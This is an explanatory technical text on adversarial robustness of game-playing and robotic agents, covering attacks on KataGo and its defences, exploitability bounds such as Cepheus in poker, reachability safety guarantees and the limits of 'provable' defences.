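Researchers define robustness for image classifiers by a ball of radius ε. Tseng and colleagues could not do this for Go, because the right reply often changes with the opponent's move, so they proposed three definitions of their own.

*Human robustness* compares the program with a person of ordinary skill. A hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game may hand some of the program's decisions to this person. The program is human-robust against a given set of opponents if there is no point at which the person would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. Because the observer chooses when to hand over a decision, the person does not need to foresee the program's failures. However, the person does not know how the game would otherwise have ended.

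The word "intentionally" excludes lucky mistakes. Some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which can accidentally spoil a trap, but they would lose this protection as they improved. The definition also has to specify the opponents, because an absurd opponent could play perfectly against the program and resign as soon as a person took over from the program.

This definition avoids measuring a victim's shortfall against a best response, which nobody can compute for Go. It also covers attackers who alter observations. A classifier that small image changes can fool is probably not human-robust, since people hardly notice such changes. None of the defended Go programs met the standard. An amateur could counter most of the cyclic attacks by capturing the small group inside the loop, and the gift attack by declining to offer the stones.

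*Training-compute robustness* is the computation that an attacker needs to train a successful adversary. For a victim policy $\pi_\nu$ with a fixed amount of search, it is

$$C_p(\pi_\nu) = \min_{\pi_\alpha} \left\{ \text{cost of training } \pi_\alpha \;:\; \Pr(\pi_\alpha \text{ beats } \pi_\nu) \ge 1 - p \right\}$$

where the adversary may use no more computation per move than the victim. With $p = 0.5$, this is the cost of the cheapest adversary that wins at least half its games. It can never exceed the cost of training the victim, because an attacker could repeat that training and obtain an equal player. If the attacker can copy the victim's weights, the cost at this level is zero, so the measure makes sense only when the weights are secret.

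Experiments can only place an upper limit on $C_p$. The atari adversary wins 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the victim's training compute. An attack that needs less compute might exist, and a failed attempt to find one would not rule it out.

*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly the victim's results against an adversary improve as the victim searches more. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues measured how much extra search each program needed to pull ahead of a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. The defended programs needed more than this against the strongest adversaries, but did reasonably well against the atari and gift adversaries.

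### What the defences gained

In the experiments, defending against a known attack that does not change took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely, if somebody could find faster ways to produce varied attacks.

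An attacker needs only one attack that is missing from the collection, however. The following table compares the costs, counting the training of any earlier adversary from which the attacker started:

| Victim | Adversary | Cost relative to victim's training | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo May 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 13% | 47% at 4,096 |
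| KataGo December 2023 | Fine-tuned cyclic | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo May 2024 | Larger loops | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Last of the series | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |

The 10% figure for the original attack is lower than the 14% given earlier because Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

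With KataGo's own defence, the compute needed for an attack hardly changed between 2022 and 2024 relative to the compute used to train KataGo. The attack's compute rose from 2,223 to 3,671 GPU-days, but KataGo's total training compute almost doubled over the same period. The best attack also became less reliable. The undefended network lost 72% of games even with 10 million visits, whereas the May 2024 network lost 56% with only 65,536.

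The nine rounds gave more protection, but mainly when the network searched heavily. At 256 visits, the atari adversary won more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, less than the original adversary had needed to learn to exploit the undefended network. At 4,096 visits, neither outside attacker won more than 5%. The last adversary of the series did much better, but it had learned from every intermediate victim, and an outsider would have to reproduce the series to do the same.

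Even the protection at high search is uncertain, because an adversary's training can stall and then suddenly succeed. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it found a strategy that worked against deep search. The atari and stall adversaries had stopped improving by the end of training, but longer training or a different starting point might have produced a similar jump.

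All these defences keep the victim fixed once training ends. Tseng and colleagues also propose letting the victim continue learning while an attacker searches for weaknesses, so that an attack might stop working before the attacker has perfected it. Another option is to change self-play itself, for instance by training against a varied population or aiming for an equilibrium.

### Networks since 2024

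The May 2024 network was the strongest of its size, but not KataGo's strongest overall. A larger series appeared that same month, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack it because their software would have needed further work to run it. Pelrine's win with the larger loops on 4 July 2024 was against the older December network. The conference version of the study, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), reports the same main figures.

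KataGo has changed considerably since then. Its training site lists new, very strong networks from March and April 2026, including a larger one that also generates self-play games. By August 2026, KataGo had also released transformer networks. According to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, these misread complicated fights less often. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis based on these networks, reported no games against adversaries.

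Nobody appears to have published a test of any adversary, existing or newly trained, against these newer networks. The latest known results are for the May 2024 network, which is now more than two years old. The newer networks may resist the old adversaries, as each defended network before them did.

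## Guarantees that hold against every opponent

Further attacks on KataGo's newer networks might find another weakness, but failed attacks would never prove that none is left. A guarantee has to cover opponents that nobody has trained yet. Researchers have obtained such a guarantee for a popular form of poker, and engineers can compute similar ones for simple pursuit problems.

### Minimax value, best response and exploitability

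Let $J(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha, 0)$ again be the victim's mean return when its observations are truthful. In a two-player zero-sum game, the *minimax value* is the highest mean return that any policy can secure against all opponents:

$$v^* = \max_{\pi_\nu} \min_{\pi_\alpha} J(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha, 0)$$

A best response to a particular victim is an opponent's policy that makes the victim's return as low as possible:

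$$b(\pi_\nu) \in \arg\min_{\pi_\alpha} J(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha, 0)$$

The victim's exploitability is the difference between the value of the game and what the victim gets against a best response:

$$E(\pi_\nu) = v^* - J(\pi_\nu, b(\pi_\nu), 0)$$

$E(\pi_\nu)$ is zero for a perfect policy and positive for any other. A proof that it is at most $e$ guarantees that the victim's mean return is at least $v^* - e$ against every opponent the rules allow.

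In rock-paper-scissors, the value is 0 points per round. For three victims that ignore earlier rounds, the mean scores are:

| Victim | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock 100% | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rock 50%, paper 25%, scissors 25% | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each hand one third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against the second victim, paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, so the victim loses 0.25 points per round on average. An opponent who mixes hands gets a weighted average of the three columns, so checking three hands covers every opponent, and the last column is exact.

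### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

A trained adversary is one candidate for the best response. The true best response does at least as much damage, so for any adversary $\pi_\alpha$

$$E(\pi_\nu) \ge v^* - J(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha, 0)$$

Wang and colleagues describe their Go adversaries in these terms because nobody can compute a best response in a game that large. If two Go players swap colours after every game, the value is a 50% win rate by symmetry. If an adversary wins 97% of such games, its victim's exploitability is therefore at least 47 percentage points. With a 10% win rate, the lower bound is negative and so uninformative.

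*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) introduces a general method for learning approximate best responses. Like the attack on KataGo, the method trains a network against a frozen victim and uses the victim's policy to predict replies during the tree search. In games with hidden cards, it also uses that policy to infer which cards the victim is likely to hold.

Timbers and colleagues applied the method to two Go programs that they had trained in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program. The two differed only in how their value networks learned. The first won 23% of its games against the second, but the learned attacker beat the second in about 40% of games and the first in only 20%. The researchers conclude that the weaker player was less exploitable.

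Two lower bounds are not enough to support that conclusion, because the first program's weaknesses may have been harder for the attacker to learn. Timbers and colleagues got results of around 90% when they instead trained the attacker on a curriculum, starting with a victim that ran one simulation per move and ending with one that ran 800. Wang and colleagues read the Timbers chart as showing a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. The victims were already this exploitable before the attack improved.

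The gap between estimates is even larger in poker. Players measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of two forced bets. A player who folded every hand would lose 750. Against a reproduction of Slumbot, a strong program for no-limit Texas hold'em, the learned attacker won 1,259. An older method that relies on poker-specific rules had won 522 and 763 against the original Slumbot in two of its settings, but it won 4,020 when it could only check or call in the first two betting rounds.

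Exploitability also does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, a small game, Timbers and colleagues compared a player that always folds with one that used a rough approximation of perfect play. Their exploitabilities were almost identical, 1 and 1.01, but the attacker took longer to learn to exploit the second player. An upper bound on exploitability is therefore useful even when attacks fail, and a high exploitability does not necessarily mean that an attack is easy to find.

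### An upper bound in poker

In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards and bet in fixed amounts on who has the better hand. Bowling, Burch and colleagues computed a strategy for this game called Cepheus (*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, 2017, an extended version of their 2015 article in *Science*). Its exploitability, the most that any opponent can win against it on average, is 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game.

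They chose a threshold of 1 for calling the game "essentially" solved. Suppose somebody plays the perfect counter-strategy for 70 years, 12 hours a day, at 200 hands an hour. That makes about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so 1.64 standard deviations of the average result are

$$1.64 \times \frac{5}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}} \approx 0.00105 \text{ big blinds}$$

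With an exploitability below this figure, Cepheus still has at least a 1-in-20 chance of being ahead after the whole lifetime of play.

The computation used *counterfactual regret minimization*, a form of self-play with a convergence proof. For each action at each decision, the algorithm keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. If the totals for raising, calling and folding are 3, 1 and −4, it raises 75% of the time and calls 25% of the time.

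Bowling and colleagues used a variant, CFR+, that resets negative totals to zero. Suppose folding's total falls to −4, and folding then turns out to be better by 2. In the original method, the total rises to −2 and the strategy still never folds. In CFR+, the total rises from zero to 2, so the strategy immediately starts to fold sometimes. CFR+ also goes through the entire game on each pass, while earlier programs usually sampled parts of it.

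The game has 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, or 1.38 × 10<sup>13</sup> after removing symmetries, such as hands that differ only in suit. Storing the totals and the strategy would have taken 262 terabytes. The researchers compressed them to under 11 terabytes and spread them across the disks of a 200-machine cluster. The cluster made 1,579 passes in 68.5 days, using 900 years of processor time.

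The guarantee comes from a separate calculation on the finished strategy. Once Cepheus's probabilities are fixed, a program can work backwards from the end of every possible hand. At each of the opponent's decisions, the betting so far determines how likely Cepheus is to hold each pair of cards, so the program can pick the action that wins the opponent the most money on average. No opponent can do better than one who plays these actions. Researchers long thought this calculation was impossible for a game this size, until a 2011 method sped it up by exploiting the structure of the hidden cards.

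That method also let researchers measure older programs whose weaknesses nobody had known. Units in the table are thousandths of a big blind per game:

| Program | Exploitability | Loss in play against Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

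The 2009 program did slightly better in play than its predecessor but was far more exploitable. CFR-BR and Hyperborean 2011 lost to Cepheus at about the same rate, although the best opponent could win almost three times as much from Hyperborean as from CFR-BR. Matches against a nearly perfect player revealed little about the worst case because such a player is not built to target particular weaknesses.

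A policy with such a guarantee can still win by a wide margin. Picking random hands in rock-paper-scissors gains nothing on average, but Cepheus beat even the top fifth of its online human opponents by 87 thousandths of a big blind per game. Professionals commonly aim for 50 thousandths against weaker players.

Cepheus is a table of probabilities, not a neural network, but the same check would work for a network if a program could run the network at every decision point. Go has around 10<sup>170</sup> decision points, too many for either a table or the check.

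### Keeping a robot safe from a pursuer

Many robot problems do not require a good score in every situation, only that the robot stays out of certain states, such as a collision. A *reachability game* asks from which starting states the victim can do this whatever the opponent does. If moves have certain outcomes, a program can find the answer by working backwards from the set $F_0$ of failures:

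$$F_{k+1} = F_k \cup \{\, s : \text{for every } a_\nu \text{ some } a_\alpha \text{ leads from } s \text{ into } F_k \,\}$$

Each pass adds the states from which the opponent can force the victim into the set, whatever the victim does. When a pass adds no states, every state outside the set is safe.

In one example, a victim runs down a corridor towards an exit $\ell$ cells away, with an opponent $g$ cells behind it. Each turn, the victim moves up to one cell, then the opponent moves up to two. The victim escapes if it reaches the exit before the opponent catches it.

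With one cell to go, the victim escapes from any gap of at least one cell, because it moves first. With two cells to go, its step increases the gap to $g + 1$ and the opponent's move reduces it to $g - 1$. The victim needs a gap of at least one for its last step, so it is safe if $g$ is at least 2. Each additional cell adds one to the required gap, which makes the rule

$$\text{safe} \iff g \ge \ell$$

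From three cells away from the exit with a gap of three, the victim escapes an opponent who sprints, waits, feints or has trained against it for a billion games. The result also covers adversarial policies that exploit quirks of a victim's network, provided the victim runs for the exit. It depends on the speed limit, since an opponent who can move three cells per turn catches this victim just before the exit.

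The collision-avoiding robot described earlier did not use this kind of backward reasoning, and its guarantee covered only one step at a time. Working backwards from a corner identifies the earlier positions from which a hostile agent can force the robot into that corner.

For a robot with continuous positions and speeds, finding a guarantee against every opponent involves solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, a differential equation that engineers usually solve on a grid. With 100 grid points for each number in the state, a state of two numbers needs 10,000 points and a state of six needs a trillion. This growth makes the grid method infeasible for a humanoid described by 376 numbers.

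A designer can keep a neural network and still guarantee safety against every opponent by adding a *safety filter*. The filter allows the network's chosen action if it leaves the robot in a safe state whatever the opponent does next, and otherwise substitutes an action that does. The guarantee holds however badly the network behaves, but someone must first compute the set of safe states, which is hard for a complicated robot.

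Learned versions avoid the grid by training a network to estimate which states are safe, often with a simulated opponent that trains alongside the victim. This estimate is not a proof. If a learned policy survives against that opponent from all of 3,000 randomly chosen starting states, we can be 95% confident that it fails from at most 0.1% of such states, but only against the same opponent. Extending the claim to every opponent requires a proof that the learned safe set meets the backward condition above at each of its states.

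Timbers and colleagues tested how close a learned opponent can come to the exact worst case in *Scotland Yard*, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive across a map. They built four maps small enough for exact calculation. Against victims that approximated perfect play, their learned attackers reached 95% to almost 100% of the exact exploitability. Calculating the exact figure for the full map would take too much computation, so the size of any shortfall there is unknown.

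### What a proof about training covers

Two defences against adversarial policies carry the word "provable" in their titles. Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, consider an attacker who has only partly taken over another agent, for example by hijacking a machine that sometimes still follows its original program. At each step, the agent follows the attacker's policy with probability $\epsilon_\pi$, called the *attack budget*, and its usual policy $\hat{\pi}_\alpha$ otherwise:

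$$\pi_\alpha^{\text{mixed}} = (1 - \epsilon_\pi)\, \hat{\pi}_\alpha + \epsilon_\pi\, \pi_\alpha$$

A budget of 1 gives the attacker full control, as in the robot games and Go.

One of their results is a guarantee about a finished policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the victim's discounted return changes by at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

whatever the attacker's policy is. This holds for any victim, including a neural network. But it is about as weak as the similar bound of Zhang and colleagues, since with γ = 0.99 it is informative only for budgets below 0.5%.

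A simple calculation gives a better sense of how quickly the protection fades. Over a game of $T$ steps, the attacker never gets control with probability $(1 - \epsilon_\pi)^T$, and such games go exactly as they would without an attack. A victim that normally wins 95% of its games therefore still wins at least

$$0.95 \times (1 - \epsilon_\pi)^T$$

For 100 steps, that is 86% at a budget of 0.1%, 35% at 1%, and practically zero at 20%, one of the budgets Liu and colleagues used in their experiments.

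Their main theorem concerns training. When the victim and the attacker learn at the same speed, they can chase each other in circles, as rock, paper and scissors do. Liu and colleagues therefore let the attacker learn much faster. In the simplest version, the attacker computes a full best response, the victim takes one small step to improve against it, and the cycle repeats. The quantity to minimise is the victim's worst return within the budget, with the sign reversed:

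$$\text{Expl}(\pi_\nu) = -\min_{\pi_\alpha} J\big(\pi_\nu,\ (1 - \epsilon_\pi)\hat{\pi}_\alpha + \epsilon_\pi \pi_\alpha,\ 0\big)$$

After enough rounds $N$, the average over all the victim's policies during training comes within a chosen margin $\delta$ of the best achievable figure:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \text{Expl}(\pi_\nu^t) \le \min_{\pi_\nu} \text{Expl}(\pi_\nu) + \delta$$

This is a strong result for this kind of problem, because it rules out getting stuck at a policy that is only better than similar ones. It holds even for $\epsilon_\pi = 1$. But its assumptions exclude the victims in the robot games and Go. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, and it covers only policies that store a separate probability for every action in every state. A network shares its weights across states, so changing its behaviour in one state also changes it in others.

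The number of rounds is a polynomial in the number of states, among other things, which makes the algorithm impractical for Go, with its 10<sup>172</sup> states. A second version replaces the full best response with ordinary gradient steps, but the step sizes in the theorem are proportional to $\delta^8$ for the victim and $\delta^4$ for the attacker, so halving the margin $\delta$ makes the victim's steps 256 times smaller. The guarantee also applies only to the average over a sequence of policies. A developer who deploys one at random gets the guarantee only on average over that choice, and the last policy may be worse.

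Liu and colleagues tested their method in two games. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, they searched the whole game tree to find the attacker's exact best response, so the measured exploitabilities are true worst cases. In RoboSumo, a wrestling game for simulated robots, they trained attackers with PPO instead. These attackers did worse against victims trained with the new method than against victims trained with self-play or two other methods. This is good evidence of an improvement, but a different attacker might still do better, and the theorem does not apply to the robots' networks.

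*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a provable defence for two-player games and reports that it significantly outperforms earlier training methods, both in robustness to adversaries and in ordinary play. In a zero-sum game, a policy from an exact equilibrium would have zero exploitability, so a proof that training reaches one would be valuable. Extending such a proof to a trained network still requires a bound on the network's distance from the equilibrium, which good results against trained adversaries cannot provide.

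Cepheus shows the difference most clearly. CFR+ also has a convergence proof, but Bowling and colleagues got the figure of 0.986 by stopping training and calculating the worst case for the resulting strategy, not from the proof.

### Comparing the guarantees

| Result | Opponents covered | Main assumptions | Size of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned best response (Timbers and colleagues) | The trained one only | Attacker can query the victim's policy | Go, about 10<sup>170</sup> decision points |
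| Exact best response (Bowling and colleagues) | All | Two players, zero-sum, known strategy | 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points |
| Reachability on a grid | All within stated limits on movement | Known physics, avoiding failure is the goal | A handful of dimensions |
| Bound on lost return (Liu and colleagues) | All within a small attack budget | Known usual opponent | Any, but uninformative for long games |
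| Convergence theorem (Liu and colleagues) | All within any attack budget | Finite states and actions, no network | Exact test in three-card poker |
| PATROL's experiments | Adversaries used in the tests | Two players | Trained game agents |

Outside two-player zero-sum games, a worst-case guarantee is still possible but may be useless. Liu and colleagues assume the attacker only wants to lower the victim's return, whatever the other agent's original aims were. In the earlier example of a narrow road, a hostile driver who parks across it holds every victim to a score of 0. A car that never leaves home also scores 0, so its worst-case score is the same as the best driver's.

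A limited budget avoids this by assuming that the other driver behaves normally most of the time. Speed limits in the corridor also restrict what the other driver can do. Both assumptions make the guarantee more useful by excluding some opponents, but a developer has to defend them because a real driver might, for example, exceed the speed limit.

In an equilibrium of a game with more than two players, no player can profit by changing policy alone, but two who change together may be able to greatly reduce a third player's return. In the traffic experiments of Peng and colleagues, for example, several neutral cars worked together against victims that had no designated opponent. A player can plan for such groups by treating all the others as one opponent, but the return it can then guarantee may be very low.

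### Opponents and observation errors together

None of these guarantees covers false observations. Cepheus's exploitability would be meaningless if an attacker could make it misread its own cards. A guarantee against an opponent and an observation attacker who work together has the form

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha \in \Pi_\alpha}\ \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} J(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha, \delta) \ge c$$

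Such a guarantee is stronger than separate guarantees against each of them, as the number game showed when an accomplice lowered the observation by 0.2. Nobody appears to have proved one for a neural-network policy in a game of any size. Two recent certificates, CAMP (2025) and the risk-sensitive bound of Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), still hold the other agents' behaviour fixed.

The Policy Smoothing bound of Kumar and colleagues suggests one way to get there. It holds in any environment, and each opponent policy defines one. Suppose somebody proved that the smoothed victim, with noise on its observations, wins with probability at least $p_{\min}$ against every opponent when nobody alters those observations. The formula increases with $p$, so the victim would then win with probability at least

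$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_{\min}) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

against every such opponent and every observation attack within the budget $B$. The formula would take care of the false observations, and the unsolved part would be $p_{\min}$, an upper bound on exploitability in another form.

In an evenly balanced game, even perfect play guarantees winning only half the games. With $p_{\min} = 0.5$, the combined guarantee is 31% for $B = \sigma/2$ and 16% for $B = \sigma$. A certificate against one fixed opponent can start from a 95% win rate because that opponent may be weak.

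In simple problems like the corridor, a safety margin can protect the victim against every opponent. Suppose the victim waits behind a locked door, five cells from the exit, and an attacker can change the victim's reading of the gap by up to two cells. If the victim leaves only when the reading is at least seven, the true gap is at least five and no opponent within the speed limit can catch it. However, it then stays inside at readings of five and six, when it could often have escaped.

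The corridor is easy because running for the exit is right whatever the gap, so the victim needs no further readings once it has left. With an exit at each end, the victim might have to choose its direction again at every step, and an attacker could mislead it each time. Working backwards would then require tracking every position the opponent might occupy given all the readings so far, a much larger calculation than for true positions alone.
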